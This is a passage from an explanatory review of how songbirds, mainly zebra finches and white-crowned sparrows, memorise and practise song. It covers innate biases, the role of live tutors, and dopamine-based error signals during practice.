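Hand-rearing reduces this problem but does not remove it. Nelson and his colleagues took 28 mountain white-crowned sparrows from their nests at four to seven days old and tested them about a week later. All of them chirped more at songs of their own subspecies than at those of Nuttall's sparrows, according to Scientific American's *Birds Show Strong Musical Preferences*. After ten days of tutoring with both kinds of song, they chirped more at the songs they had been taught. Learning had quickly added to the initial preference, but the birds had spent their first days within earshot of local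 males. That early exposure could matter, because *Social and auditory experience shapes forebrain responsiveness in zebra finches* reports that experience affects the brain before zebra finches start to memorise song.

Birds raised by foster parents of another species provide a better test, because their early experience favours the wrong song. Hudson and her colleagues cite a 2017 study by Wheatcroft and Qvarnström in which young flycatchers raised this way still responded more to their own species' song.

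Researchers have also looked for the preference at younger ages. In *Song discrimination by nestling collared flycatchers during early development*, McFarlane, Söderberg and colleagues (2016) measured how much oxygen nestlings used while listening, since a bird may react to a song before it can move or call in response. Nine-day-old collared flycatchers reacted more strongly to their own species' song than to the songs of two other species. But this age group had only nine birds, and only one of them heard the song of the closely related pied flycatcher. By 12 days the pattern had reversed, perhaps because the nestlings treated foreign songs as a sign of danger.

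### A template or a bias in attention

Marler explained selective learning by proposing that a young bird has an innate "auditory template", a rough specification of its species' song. In this theory, as Soha (2017) describes it in *The auditory template hypothesis*, the template directs attention to suitable songs, helps the bird memorise them and later guides its singing. Soha suggests that the template also influences which songs the bird finally keeps.

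Marler distinguished "latent" templates, which have no effect until the bird hears a song that activates them, from "preactive" templates, which work without any such experience. A preactive template could explain why isolated birds with intact hearing sing more normally than deaf birds. Neither group has a tutor's song to copy, but the hearing birds can compare their own voices with whatever template they were born with.

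Petrinovich rejected much of this theory and proposed instead that a young bird attends to certain sounds and gradually stops responding as they become familiar. On this account, what the bird learns depends on what holds its attention, so it needs no internal model of a song. This fits the whistle experiment well, because the whistle made the birds learn thrush notes that no template for white-crowned sparrow song should contain. It also fits the results with live tutors, which interest young birds more than loudspeakers do.

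A bias in attention is less able to explain what birds do with what they have learned. In *Vocal syntax development in the white-crowned sparrow (Zonotrichia leucophrys)*, researchers taught young males separate phrases without ever playing them a complete song. The birds assembled the phrases in the order typical of their species, which attention to the right sounds would not explain. They also learned phrases from other species, which again suggests that white-crowned sparrows, unlike swamp sparrows, do not select mainly by the sound of individual notes.

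Chaffinches raised by canaries similarly learn the sounds of canary song but sing them with chaffinch phrasing or timing (*Mechanisms of species diversity in birdsong learning*).

Marler and Sherman (1983), in *Song structure without auditory feedback*, deafened swamp sparrows and song sparrows at 17 to 23 days old, before they had begun even subsong. The birds still developed songs with some of the structure typical of their species, and the song sparrows' songs had more segments than the swamp sparrows'. Since the birds could not hear themselves to match their songs to an auditory template, part of this structure must come from the way their brains and bodies produce song.

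The innate contribution therefore seems to have more than one source. A simple cue affects what the bird memorises, and other influences, some of which do not require hearing, affect how it arranges what it has memorised. "Template" is a reasonable name for all of these together, but it can suggest a single stored picture of a song, which nobody has found.

Researchers also don't yet know whether the preferences they measure in young birds cause the birds to learn one song over another. If they do, birds with a stronger preference for a song should copy it better. Fujii and colleagues describe two early zebra finch studies that looked for this relationship. One found none and the other had mixed results, but both measured preferences in adults that had already finished learning. A more recent study found that young birds' preferences predicted how well they later imitated the song, but this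 correlation could also arise if some birds were more attentive than others. A stronger test would be to change a bird's preference experimentally before it learns and see whether its song changes too.

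## How a zebra finch memorises its tutor's song, and why it stops

Researchers have come close to such a test in zebra finches by changing, before a young bird learns, what it treats as worth copying. They have also implanted one feature of a song memory and made adults add syllables to a finished song. Zebra finches suit this work because they grow up fast and breed readily in captivity. Only the males sing, and each adult male repeats one short "motif", a few syllables separated by silent gaps, in much the same way for the rest of his life.

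### Memorising and practising overlap

A male zebra finch memorises, practises and fixes his song in about three months. He starts to sing in a variable, rambling way at about 30 days old, and by day 90 he is sexually mature and has a stable song (*Dynamic transcriptome landscape in the song nucleus HVC*). Tanaka, Sun and colleagues (2018) report in *A mesocortical dopamine circuit enables the cultural transmission of vocal behaviour* that memorising also begins at about day 30. By day 45, a male living with a tutor has heard enough to copy the tutor's song accurately, but is only starting to match his own voice to it.

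A male that meets several tutors may copy a later one. *Social influences on song learning in zebra finches* (Slater, 1995) reports that young males given a series of tutors copied one they met between days 35 and 65.

| Age in days | Memorising | Singing |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 | Begins | Begins, with variable early song |
| About 45 | Already enough for an accurate copy, if a tutor has been present | The bird starts to match its song to the memory |
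| About 65 | Usually ends, if the bird has had an adequate tutor | Practice continues |
| About 90 | | The song becomes stable |

So a 50-day-old male may be practising one song while he can still memorise another.

In 1985, Eales showed that day 65 is not a fixed limit. Young males that had no adequate tutor during the usual period could still learn from one they met afterwards. Slater found that when males had no contact with a singing male during that period, some learned later than usual, and others sang their father's song instead, which they had heard in the nest.

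A singing male is not always an adequate tutor for a young zebra finch. In *The influence of visual stimuli on song tutor choice*, young males whose only tutor was a different colour form from their parents were more likely to delay learning until after the usual period, or to use parts of their father's song. Other young males, given a choice of two tutors, learned mainly from the one that looked like the birds that had reared them. A finch's memory of its parents' appearance therefore affects which song it stores and how long it keeps looking for one.

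Young male zebra finches practise singing even without a tutor. In *Practice and song development in zebra finches*, Slater and Jones isolated males from day 35 to day 70 and then gave them a tutor. After day 50, the isolated birds practised in 60 to 80 per cent of the ten-minute periods in which the researchers monitored them. A late start to memorising therefore does not simply reflect a delay in song development as a whole.

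These results are better evidence that experience helps to end a sensitive period than anything in the work on chicks, where some birds lost the ability to imprint at the usual age even when kept in the dark. But the results do not show that a finch without a tutor could go on memorising indefinitely.

### Why a live singer matters

Young zebra finches copy songs far better from adults they live with than from recordings. They can even copy another species' song from a live tutor. *Social interactions and song learning* reviews experiments in which playback through a loudspeaker, or a sound link to a tutor the finches could not see, produced little or no copying. Who is singing seems to matter more to a zebra finch than what the song sounds like, whereas a white-crowned sparrow normally needs to hear the right opening whistle before it will copy a taped song.

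Young males can also learn a song without a live adult. Ofer Tchernichovski and his colleagues played young males a short burst of recorded song whenever the birds pecked a key. In *Vocal Imitation in Zebra Finches is Inversely Related to Model Abundance* (1999), they report that 40 playbacks of the motif a day, lasting 30 seconds in total, were enough for a fairly complete copy. Birds that heard more song copied it less well.

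So neither hearing too little song nor loudspeaker distortion explains why finches ignore ordinary recordings. *Neural circuit for social authentication in song learning* suggests that birds learn better when they trigger the song themselves because they are more attentive or motivated. A live tutor may have a similar effect. *Female calls promote song learning in male juvenile zebra finches* found that females, which never sing, can also improve a young male's copying.

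### A dopamine signal when a tutor sings

Tanaka and his colleagues looked for a signal in the young bird's brain that would distinguish a live tutor from other sources of song. They focused on the periaqueductal grey (PAG), a midbrain structure with neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that affects how other neurons respond and learn. Some of these neurons send fibres to HVC.

The researchers recorded from the PAG of young males that had not lived with an adult male since they were 15 to 30 days old. When an adult male sang nearby, 18 of 22 neurons fired more. On average, the neurons did not respond to a silent male, a female or a recording, even one of a recent tutor. Playing the recording while a female was present did not produce a response either, so hearing song in another bird's presence was not enough.

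To see whether this activity released dopamine in HVC, the researchers gave HVC neurons a protein that glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it. The glow increased when a tutor sang, but not in the other situations. It also did not increase in birds after the researchers destroyed their PAG dopamine neurons. This part of the study covered only 13 neurons in five birds, but its results agree with the electrical recordings. Dopamine neurons in another midbrain region, the ventral tegmental area, also reach HVC (*Integrative neural mechanisms for social communication of learned vocal behavior*), but most of the dopamine released in HVC when a tutor sings seems to come from the PAG.

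The firing in the PAG did not follow individual syllables and could continue for hundreds of milliseconds after the tutor stopped, so it carries little information about how the song goes. HVC receives that information separately, from auditory areas.

The researchers then interfered with the signal and compared the pupils' adult songs with the tutor's:

| What the researchers did to the pupil | Copying |
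|---|---|
| Destroyed dopamine fibres in HVC at about 30 days | Failed |
| Destroyed dopamine fibres in HVC at about 45 days | Normal |
| Blocked dopamine receptors in HVC during tutoring | Failed |
| Blocked dopamine receptors in HVC just after tutoring | Normal |
| Silenced the PAG during tutoring | Failed |
| Blocked dopamine receptors in Area X or the caudal mesopallium during tutoring | Normal |

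Destroying the fibres at 45 days did no harm, so a male that has already memorised a song can practise it without them. The lesion results alone could also mean that HVC needs dopamine for some general purpose before day 45, but the experiment with temporary blockers makes that less likely. Pupils about 43 days old spent an hour and a half with a tutor on each of five days, and the outcome depended on whether the drug was acting while the tutor sang. Each group had only five birds, but the effects were large.

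Silencing the PAG gives a less specific result. Those pupils also stopped turning towards the tutor, so they may have failed to copy him because they were not paying attention. Pupils with blocked receptors in HVC attended to their tutors normally but still failed to learn.

Area X is part of the basal ganglia, deep in the forebrain. Dopamine there helps a bird improve its own singing by trial and error, but it does not seem to be necessary for memorising the tutor's song. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) examine its role in trial-and-error learning in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*.

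The strongest evidence comes from switching the signal on artificially. Tanaka and his colleagues used a virus to make PAG neurons sensitive to light, and implanted optical fibres above HVC to activate the ends of those neurons. Young males without a tutor then heard 30 recorded motifs in half an hour each day for five days. Six birds that received light stimulation during the recordings copied the song significantly better than six control birds that heard the same recordings (p = 0.023). In three other birds, dopamine blockers in HVC prevented the stimulation from improving copying.

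Dopamine in HVC is necessary for learning from a live tutor, and it can make a recording effective when no tutor is there. The stimulated birds were 61 to 71 days old when training began, which is late for a zebra finch. Their success fits Eales's finding that males without a tutor remain able to learn.

The signal acts quickly. The researchers recorded from HVC in other young males before and after a first meeting of about 35 minutes with a singing tutor. Within roughly an hour, HVC neurons had begun to respond at precise moments in a recording of his song. The birds had not yet sung, so they could not have acquired these responses by listening to themselves. A separate group soon produced more complex songs. Neither change occurred in birds whose dopamine signalling the researchers had disrupted.

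It is less certain that the PAG's response to a singing male is innate. The "tutor-naive" birds in these experiments had lived with their parents for at least their first two weeks, and may have learned then that singing males are important. Recording from birds that had never met an adult male would help show whether the response is innate or learned.

The PAG may not work alone. *Neural circuit for social authentication in song learning* reports that neurons in the locus coeruleus, a brainstem area that releases noradrenaline and influences attention, are also more active in young birds that hear a live tutor than in those that hear a recording. When the researchers used light to inhibit the connections from the locus coeruleus to NCM, a higher auditory area, NCM neurons responded less to a singing tutor and the birds learned his song less well. This second signal therefore contributes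 to learning through an auditory area instead of HVC.

### Implanting the length of a syllable

Dopamine can determine when a bird stores a song, but the song's details have to reach HVC by another route. In 2012, Todd Roberts and his colleagues found that young finches could not copy a tutor's song if light pulses disrupted activity in their HVC while the tutor sang. HVC is therefore needed to take in a song as well as to sing it.

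One of HVC's inputs comes from NIf, a small auditory area. In 2019, Wenchan Zhao, Roberts and colleagues tested whether activity in this pathway could create a memory without a tutor. They made the connections from NIf to HVC sensitive to light, then activated them in young males at the age when their fathers would have tutored them. Some males received long pulses of light and others short ones.

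Zhao and Roberts explain in TheScienceBreaker's *How Does Memory Guide Learning?* that birds given long pulses grew up to sing abnormally long syllables, and birds given short pulses sang abnormally short ones. The experiment implanted only the duration of syllables, not a complete song or any particular tutor's song. In UT Southwestern's *Implanted memories teach birds a song* (2019), Roberts says that other circuits, still to be identified, may supply features such as pitch and the order of sounds.

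The stimulation had the same effect on syllable length when a live tutor was present. Zhao's dissertation, *Finding the Engram*, reports that these birds learned from the artificial activity and not from the tutor. The artificial pattern may have overridden a memory that was forming through another pathway. It may also have disrupted the pathway that normally carries the timing of the tutor's song, leaving the bird with nothing else to learn from.

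Zhao and her colleagues also destroyed the connection between NIf and HVC in some birds before tutoring and in others afterwards. Only the birds that lost it afterwards could copy the song. They concluded that the pathway helps to form the memory but that the memory is stored elsewhere. Arthur Leblois, a neuroscientist who was not involved, writes in Bordeaux Neurocampus' *Comment on article “Inception of memories that guide vocal learning”* that NIf holds a representation of the tutor's timing. That is hard to reconcile with the birds that copied normally after losing the connection, unless the timing had already been stored in a second place.

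The implanted pattern may also not work in the same way as a normal memory, which seems to be a target that the bird matches by ear, as Konishi's work with deafened sparrows suggested. The light pulses might have given the finches such a target, or they might have changed HVC so that it tends to produce long or short syllables whatever the bird hears. Deafening birds after the stimulation would help decide between these explanations, because birds that were using a target should no longer be able to match it.

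### An innate bias towards the species' timing

Makoto Araki, Yoko Yazaki-Sugiyama and their colleagues found in 2016 that zebra finches learn the length of a song's syllables more readily than the gaps between them. Young zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches learned the form of their foster parents' syllables, including how long each one lasted, but separated them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches (OIST's *The Song of Silence*). Zhao's group could also implant syllable length with light.

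This could be a limit on how the birds sing. A zebra finch might memorise Bengalese finch gaps but be unable to reproduce them, perhaps because of how it breathes. To see whether the bias also affects hearing, the researchers recorded from the auditory pallium while birds listened to song. They found that one set of neurons responded to the gaps and another to the form of the syllables (Audiology World News' *Silent gaps between birdsong syllables are the key to species-specific learning*). The gap neurons were tuned to zebra finch timing, even in birds that had grown up with Bengalese finches.

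These neurons could help a young bird pick out its own species' song while leaving it free to learn any syllables that fit the rhythm. But the evidence for this is correlational. Nobody in this study silenced the gap neurons to see whether young birds would then learn the foster parents' gaps as well as their syllables.

Experience changes other auditory neurons more easily. *Social and auditory experience shapes forebrain responsiveness in zebra finches* compared birds before the usual period for memorising song. In isolated birds, neurons in two auditory areas, Field L and NCM, which handles sound at a later stage, responded more strongly to unfamiliar zebra finch songs than to unfamiliar Bengalese finch songs. In birds with Bengalese finch foster parents, NCM neurons responded 55 per cent more strongly to the Bengalese finch songs, but Field L neurons did not show this reversal.

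The preference in isolated birds suggests an initial bias towards the species' own song, and the results from NCM show that a few weeks with foster parents can reverse part of it. The two studies do not necessarily conflict. A neuron's overall response depends on the song's syllables as well as its gaps, so NCM could come to respond more strongly to foreign syllables while particular neurons remained tuned to zebra finch rhythm. Neurons in normally reared birds responded about equally to unfamiliar songs of both species. This is odd because those birds had heard only zebra finches, and familiarity alone would predict a stronger response to zebra finch song.

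A bias in timing does not provide a complete rhythm either. Tanaka and his colleagues note that finches reared without a tutor sing abnormally long, simple syllables. *Familial bias and auditory feedback regulation of vocal babbling patterns* compared young males from four families and found that the lengths of their syllables and gaps differed between families from the day they started to sing. These differences may be genetic, but the males had also heard different fathers.

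### What tutoring changes in the auditory forebrain

If hearing a tutor helps to end the period for memorising, it should leave a lasting change in the brain. One possible change involves mTOR, a signalling pathway that helps control protein production in cells and helps experience change the connections between neurons.

In 2017, Ahmadiantehrani and London tested the mTOR pathway in the auditory forebrain of young zebra finches. *Avian models for brain mechanisms underlying altered social behavior in autism* summarises the results. Hearing a tutor activated mTOR in males old enough to memorise his song, but not in younger males or in females. Males copied less of the song when the researchers suppressed the pathway during tutoring, and also when they kept it active all the time.

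Changing mTOR activity therefore changes how well a bird learns, and the pathway seems to have to respond to the song rather than simply be on. However, constant activation also made young males engage less with their tutors, which could by itself have reduced their copying. These experiments show that mTOR affects memorising, but not that it ends the sensitive period.

The same pathway matters for imprinting in chicks. *Regulation of filial imprinting and structural plasticity by mTORC1 in newborn chickens* found that training activates part of it in the IMM and in a region that chicks use to imprint on sounds. The researchers also restored imprinting after its critical period had closed. Song learning and imprinting may therefore share some of the mechanisms for storing memories, even though chicks learn in hours and finches in weeks. But many forms of learning depend on mTOR, so this overlap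 is not evidence of a mechanism specific to sensitive periods.

Sarah London's group has also looked for longer-lasting changes in gene regulation. Their 2018 study compared males just past day 65. At that age, males that have lived with a tutor for the previous month can no longer memorise a new song, while males that have heard no tutor still can. The group found that these birds differed in chemical marks in the auditory forebrain that affect which genes a cell can use.

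Age cannot explain the differences, because the birds were the same age. The experimenters controlled which birds had a tutor, so tutoring probably caused the differences. The link between the marks and the loss of learning is still only correlational. The marks might prevent the bird from memorising another song, or they might just be a trace of having memorised one.

Tutoring has other effects on the brain that may be unrelated to the closure of the critical period. In normally reared young males, the gene *zenk* is more active in the left HVC than in the right. *Hemispheric dominance in HVC is experience-dependent in juvenile male zebra finches* found no such difference in males raised without adult song, and a brief exposure to song did not raise the gene's activity.

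### Inhibition and the finished song

More direct evidence about closure comes from HVC. In 2016, Daniela Vallentin, Michael Long and their colleagues recorded from the HVC neurons that send commands towards the vocal muscles. Playing the tutor's song made 13 of 29 such neurons fire in young birds, but none of 24 in adults.

The adult neurons still received excitatory signals from auditory areas. When the researchers blocked GABA-A receptors in HVC with a drug, the tutor's song made the adult neurons fire in patterns much like those in young birds. So inhibition normally prevents the song from having this effect in adults.

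This inhibition increased with learning, not age. At any age, birds that copied their tutor more accurately had stronger and more regular inhibition while they listened to his song. The researchers then looked at single syllables by training young birds on a synthetic song, AAAA, and later changing it to ABAB. At one stage, the birds' A was on average 78 per cent similar to the model, but their B was only 42 per cent similar. Inhibition was strongest while they heard A. In birds that had mastered both syllables, it was about equal for the two.

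Vallentin and her colleagues propose that inhibition protects the parts of the song a bird has already learned and leaves the rest open to change. If a male has mastered part A and is still working on part B, hearing the tutor would affect the HVC activity associated with B but have little effect on the activity associated with A. The bird would therefore stop learning from its tutor one part at a time, and a bird with no tutor would have no learned parts for inhibition to protect.

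The syllable experiment cannot establish this on its own. The birds sang A better, but they had also heard it for longer, so the inhibition might reflect familiarity. It might also result from good copying without helping to preserve the copy. Inhibition of this kind also cannot be the whole explanation, because even adults that had copied their tutor badly did not respond to his song. Something else, perhaps related to age, must help to suppress the response.

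*Disinhibition enables vocal repertoire expansion after a critical period* describes a later experiment that changed the inhibition in adult males. The birds heard an artificial song of two new syllables 200 times a day for four weeks. In six of them, light silenced inhibitory neurons in HVC during each playback. Another four received a control virus that did not make these neurons sensitive to light. The males with silenced neurons later sang syllables that had not been in their songs before. The researchers made the final recordings four weeks after the stimulation ended, so the new syllables were not just an immediate effect of the light.

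This is causal evidence that inhibition in HVC helps to keep an adult song from changing. It is weaker evidence about memory, because a male can sing a new syllable without copying one accurately. He might also still be able to memorise songs as an adult without being able to add them to his own, much as Konishi's female sparrows had stored songs they did not normally sing.

By adulthood the syllables also seem to belong to a single sequence. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025), researchers used brief flashes of light to excite HVC while adult males sang. The birds broke off the motif and started it again from the beginning, as if they could not easily resume from the syllable where they stopped. An adult that adds a syllable therefore has to fit it into a sequence it normally sings as a whole, whereas a young male can work on one syllable at a time.

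## How a zebra finch corrects its singing against the memory

A young male that has memorised his tutor's song still has to learn to sing it, which he does by practising up to 10,000 times a day, according to Nautilus' *What Birdsong Says About Motivation* (2025). He gets no food for a good attempt. Zebra finches also sing many renditions of their song when no other bird can hear them, as Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2021) note in *Intrinsic motivation for singing in songbirds is enhanced by temporary singing suppression*.

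### Practice as trial and error

Most researchers treat this practice as a form of reinforcement learning. The bird sings a syllable slightly differently each time, compares the result with its memory of the tutor's song, and becomes more likely to repeat the versions that came closer.

The commands for singing pass from HVC to a region called RA, and from there to the parts of the brainstem that control the voice and breathing. A side circuit runs from Area X, in the basal ganglia, through the thalamus to LMAN, a small region of the pallium, and then to RA. Birds need this side circuit to learn a song but not to produce one, according to *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*.

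In the standard account, each part of the system has a different job:

- **LMAN** makes the song vary. *Carbachol-Induced Reduction in the Activity of Adult Male Zebra Finch RA Projection Neurons* notes that even adult song depends on LMAN's circuit for its variability.
- **Area X** learns which variations turned out well.
- **Dopamine neurons** in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), part of the midbrain, signal to Area X whether a syllable was better or worse than expected.

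Adult males also vary their song more when alone than when singing to a female. *Neural dynamics underlying birdsong practice and performance* (Singh Alvarado, Goffinet and colleagues, 2021) relates this difference to practice and performance.

The dopamine signal in this account is an error in the bird's prediction of how well it will sing:

error = present quality − expected quality

The bird then adjusts its expectation by a fraction of the error:

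new expected quality = old expected quality + learning rate × error

Suppose that a perfect copy of a syllable has a quality of 100, that the bird currently expects 50, and that the learning rate is 0.2. Four renditions might go like this:

| Rendition | Present quality | Expected quality | Error | New expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | +10 | 52 |
| 2 | 47 | 52 | −5 | 51 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 | +10 | 53 |
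| 4 | 53 | 53 | 0 | 53 |

A quality of 60 is good for this bird now, but a few weeks later, when it expects 80, the same rendition would produce an error of −20. This moving standard helps a beginner, because if the bird judged its attempts against a perfect copy, all of them would be failures, including the ones worth repeating.

The error is a single number, so it doesn't specify what to change. The computer model that Kasdin and colleagues used shows how a bird could still learn from it. The model keeps a usual version of the song and adds a random variation to each rendition, then updates the usual version:

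change in usual version = learning rate × error × variation

If a bird happens to sing a syllable 10 hertz higher than usual and the result is better than expected, its usual pitch moves up. If it sings 10 hertz lower and the result is worse than expected, its usual pitch also moves up, because a negative error multiplied by a negative variation is positive. Over many renditions, the song moves towards what the bird evaluates as better.

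### Making a good syllable sound wrong

This account is hard to test just by listening to a bird, because an experimenter doesn't know how good a rendition sounded to the singer. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues therefore controlled what adult males heard. A computer detected a chosen syllable as the bird sang it and, on a random 44 per cent of renditions, played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over it, so that the bird heard an error even though it had sung normally. The snippet was as loud as normal song and contained similar frequencies.

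The researchers recorded from 125 neurons in the VTA of 26 birds, and 17 of them responded to the errors. After a distorted syllable, these neurons fired 75 per cent less on average, starting about 60 milliseconds after the distortion. When the computer left the syllable alone, the same neurons fired 77 per cent more, just after the point where the distortion would have come. The researchers confirmed that 14 of the 125 neurons projected to Area X, and 13 of those responded to the errors.

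The increase is more informative because an undistorted syllable was just the bird's ordinary one. It could only have been better than expected if the bird had come to expect distortion.

To test the role of expectation directly, the researchers distorted one syllable about half the time and another about 20 per cent of the time in ten birds. If an undistorted syllable has a quality of 100 and a distorted one 0, the bird should expect about 50 from the first syllable and 80 from the second. Hearing them undistorted should then produce errors of +50 and +20. The neurons did respond more to the first, increasing their firing by 67 per cent compared with 22 per cent for the second.

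The formula fits the decreases less well. It gives errors of −50 and −80 for the two distorted syllables, but firing fell by about the same amount for both (59 and 63 per cent). This may be because a neuron can reduce its firing only so far. Dopamine neurons show a similar pattern in experiments with food or juice.

To test whether the distorting sound was unpleasant in itself, Gadagkar and his colleagues played each bird recordings of its own distorted and undistorted songs while it was not singing. The neurons responded about equally to both, so the distortion mattered only when it seemed to result from the bird's own singing.

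This control isn't fully conclusive, since a sound that is harmless at other times might still be unpleasant when it interrupts a song. Birds can also learn to change their song to avoid something unrelated to how the song sounds. In *Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain*, birds changed the pitch of a syllable in response to mild stimulation of the skin. Five birds could no longer do this after the researchers depleted the dopamine supply to Area X. The circuit can evidently learn from more than one kind of outcome, so experiments with artificial distortion can't show that dopamine guides ordinary practice.

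### Dopamine during natural practice

Two papers published in *Nature* on the same day in March 2025 measured dopamine in young birds that were learning a song without interference.

Kasdin and his colleagues raised six males with their parents until about day 47, by which time the young birds should have memorised a song, and then isolated the males. From day 61 to day 100 they recorded each bird's song and measured the dopamine in its Area X with the same kind of glowing protein that Tanaka's group had used in HVC. The six birds had 25 distinct syllables between them.

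The researchers took 124 acoustic measurements of each rendition of a syllable, such as its pitch at different moments, and used them to calculate how far it was from the adult version the bird sang after day 90. A rendition counted as good if it was closer to the adult version than the previous 11 renditions were on average.

Dopamine rose after the best tenth of renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. These changes occurred about a quarter of a second after the syllable began, when the bird may already have been singing another. The signal therefore doesn't mark precisely which sound was good, although Kasdin and colleagues cite simulations in which learning still works with delayed and imprecise feedback.

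Dopamine was higher when the current rendition was good and lower when the recent ones had been good, as the formula predicts. If dopamine reflected only the distance from a fixed goal, and not expectation, the earlier renditions would have made no difference.

If dopamine guides learning, the song should later move towards the versions that came with more dopamine. The researchers took blocks of 150 renditions, found the acoustic direction in which dopamine increased most, and checked whether the song moved that way over the next 600 renditions. On average it did, about 15 per cent as far as it moved towards its adult form. The shift may be this small because dopamine guides only part of the change, or because 150 variable renditions give a poor estimate of the direction.

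Dopamine might also have reflected changes the bird had already made. To test this, the researchers looked at points where a song changed direction sharply. At these points, dopamine was related to where the song went next but not to where it had come from.

However, measuring quality by the bird's own adult song is somewhat circular. If dopamine reinforced arbitrary features, the song would drift towards those features, and renditions that had them would look closer to the adult version. Kasdin and his colleagues tested more directly whether dopamine tracks similarity to the tutor, but only for three syllables. In each case, the bird was beginning to include a sound from the tutor's syllable, and dopamine was higher in the renditions that included it.

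Gadagkar, who led the study, calls it the first demonstration that dopamine mediates the learning of natural behaviours during development in the Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning* (2025). But according to the paper, researchers would need to raise or lower dopamine after particular syllables in young birds to show that it causes the learning. In similar earlier experiments on adults, researchers activated the dopamine fibres in Area X each time a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, and the bird began to sing it higher.

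*Nature* later corrected the paper because a file conversion had clipped the loudest parts of the recordings, affecting 15.9 per cent of the audio data. The researchers repeated their analyses with the original audio and reached the same conclusions, according to *Author correction: Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*.

### Dopamine and acetylcholine

In *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* (2025), Qi, Schreiner and colleagues also found that dopamine in the song-related basal ganglia tracks the quality of a young bird's singing from one rendition to the next.

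The birds practised alone in soundproof rooms, and a machine-learning model scored thousands of their renditions. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) reports that dopamine began to rise whenever a bird sang, well or badly. It rose more when the bird sang better than was typical for its age, and slightly less when it sang worse.

This is compatible with Kasdin and colleagues' finding that dopamine falls after a poor rendition, because they subtracted the average response to each syllable. If dopamine rises by 5 units on average, by 6 after a good rendition and by 4 after a poor one, subtracting the average turns 6 and 4 into +1 and −1.

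Qi and her colleagues traced part of the general rise in dopamine to a second source. The song-related basal ganglia receive dopamine from the midbrain, but they also receive signals from the areas that control singing. These signals trigger the local release of acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, which makes the dopamine fibres release more dopamine. So dopamine can increase just because the bird is singing, before the brain has evaluated the result.

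Only dopamine tracked the quality of the song, but when the researchers blocked either dopamine or acetylcholine in the basal ganglia, the birds made less progress, even though they still sang a lot. The general rise in dopamine therefore doesn't seem to be what makes a young finch want to practise, or at least not the only thing. It might bring dopamine to a level at which Area X can learn, or acetylcholine might affect learning in some other way.

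Blocking dopamine with a drug gives stronger evidence of causation than the correlations between dopamine and song. But blocking it for a whole practice session removes both the general rise in dopamine and the differences in dopamine between good and bad renditions, so the experiment can't show that learning depends on those differences.

### Where the corrections take hold

After singing a successful variation, the bird has to retain it. Researchers had proposed that a correction first changes the connections between the pallium and the basal ganglia, and that other circuits later take it over. In *A synaptic locus of song learning*, Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues (2026) tested this by using light and drugs to alter particular connections in young zebra finches. They identified the connections to the basal ganglia that produce rapid changes in the song, and found that these changes take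 hours to consolidate. Briefly increasing activity in the basal ganglia made the birds learn faster for a while and left a lasting change in their song.

Dopamine also seems to matter after a bird has learned its song. In the preprint *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) found that dopamine rose briefly as birds began a song sequence. Early in learning, these increases came later in the sequence, and they moved towards the start as the song matured. When the researchers used light to inhibit dopamine signalling at the start of the sequence in adults, the song gradually deteriorated.

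A dopamine signal at the start of a song might be a prediction, since dopamine neurons in other experiments respond to cues that predict a reward, and beginning a well-practised song could be such a cue. The signal could also help to start the movements. In either case, it can't be an evaluation of sounds the bird hasn't made yet, so dopamine in these birds does more than mark individual syllables as good or bad.

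### The missing comparison

This arrangement lets a bird pursue a goal that its genes don't specify. Every normal male develops dopamine neurons that connect to Area X and a circuit that can learn from them, but which song counts as correct depends on who taught him. A male raised by Bengalese finches presumably uses the same circuit to practise their syllables. These sounds aren't good or bad in themselves, which is why Gadagkar's birds showed no error response to recordings.

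To correct its singing, some part of the finch's brain has to use the memory of the tutor's song to judge each attempt. *Correctness is its own reward* describes this as constructing an internal reward function, which in an ordinary reinforcement learning task would be supplied by the environment. Nobody knows how or where the finch's brain does this.

Gadagkar and his colleagues point out that the brain would need three pieces of information at each moment of the song: what the bird should hear, what it does hear, and how likely it was to sing correctly. Researchers have found possible pathways in the brain for each.

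What the bird hears could reach the dopamine neurons through AIV, a region next to RA that receives signals from auditory areas. *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* found that damage to AIV impairs learning. The expectation could come from Area X, which connects back to the VTA through the ventral pallidum, another part of the basal ganglia. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* notes that the ventral pallidum also receives signals from AIV, so the two kinds of information could meet there.

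The memory of what the bird should hear is the hardest part to locate. HVC is an obvious candidate because it keeps time during the song, but its neurons that project to Area X seem to lose their auditory inputs while the bird sings, as *Auditory synapses to song premotor neurons are gated off during vocalization in zebra finches* reports. HVC might instead send its timing to the auditory system, where another region could compare the sound with the memory. *Synaptic connectivity of sensorimotor circuits for vocal imitation in the songbird* describes HVC's pathway to an auditory area called Avalanche as important for evaluating performance during learning.

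A young bird may need more than timing to compare its song with the memory, because its syllables might not yet be in the tutor's order. In *Songbirds work around computational complexity by learning song vocabulary independently of sequence* (2017), Lipkind, Zai and colleagues taught young males one song and then replaced it with another in which both the syllables and their order had changed. The birds altered each syllable to match the most similar sound in the new song, even if that sound came at a different point. This way, a bird doesn't have to try every possible pairing of its syllables with the tutor's. The result also means that a young bird can't be comparing its song with the memory just by lining the two up from the beginning.

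### Biases in the finished song

An error signal based on recent performance averages zero once a bird stops improving, so its finished song can still differ from the tutor's. Some of these differences are similar from bird to bird.

Male finches that have never heard a tutor still develop a song, though with unusually long syllables. *Self-organization of songbird neural sequences during social isolation* reports that HVC in such birds can produce long, repeatable sequences of activity, although these are less reliable than normal.

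In *Evolution of song culture in the zebra finch*, Fehér (2009) used isolated males to find out what happens when the tutor's song is abnormal. She and her colleagues housed some of them one-to-one with a young male in a soundproof chamber, then used the pupils as tutors for the next generation. They also let an isolate found a small colony. The young males imitated the isolates' songs but changed certain features, and their own pupils changed them further. Within three or four generations, the songs resembled those of wild zebra finches.

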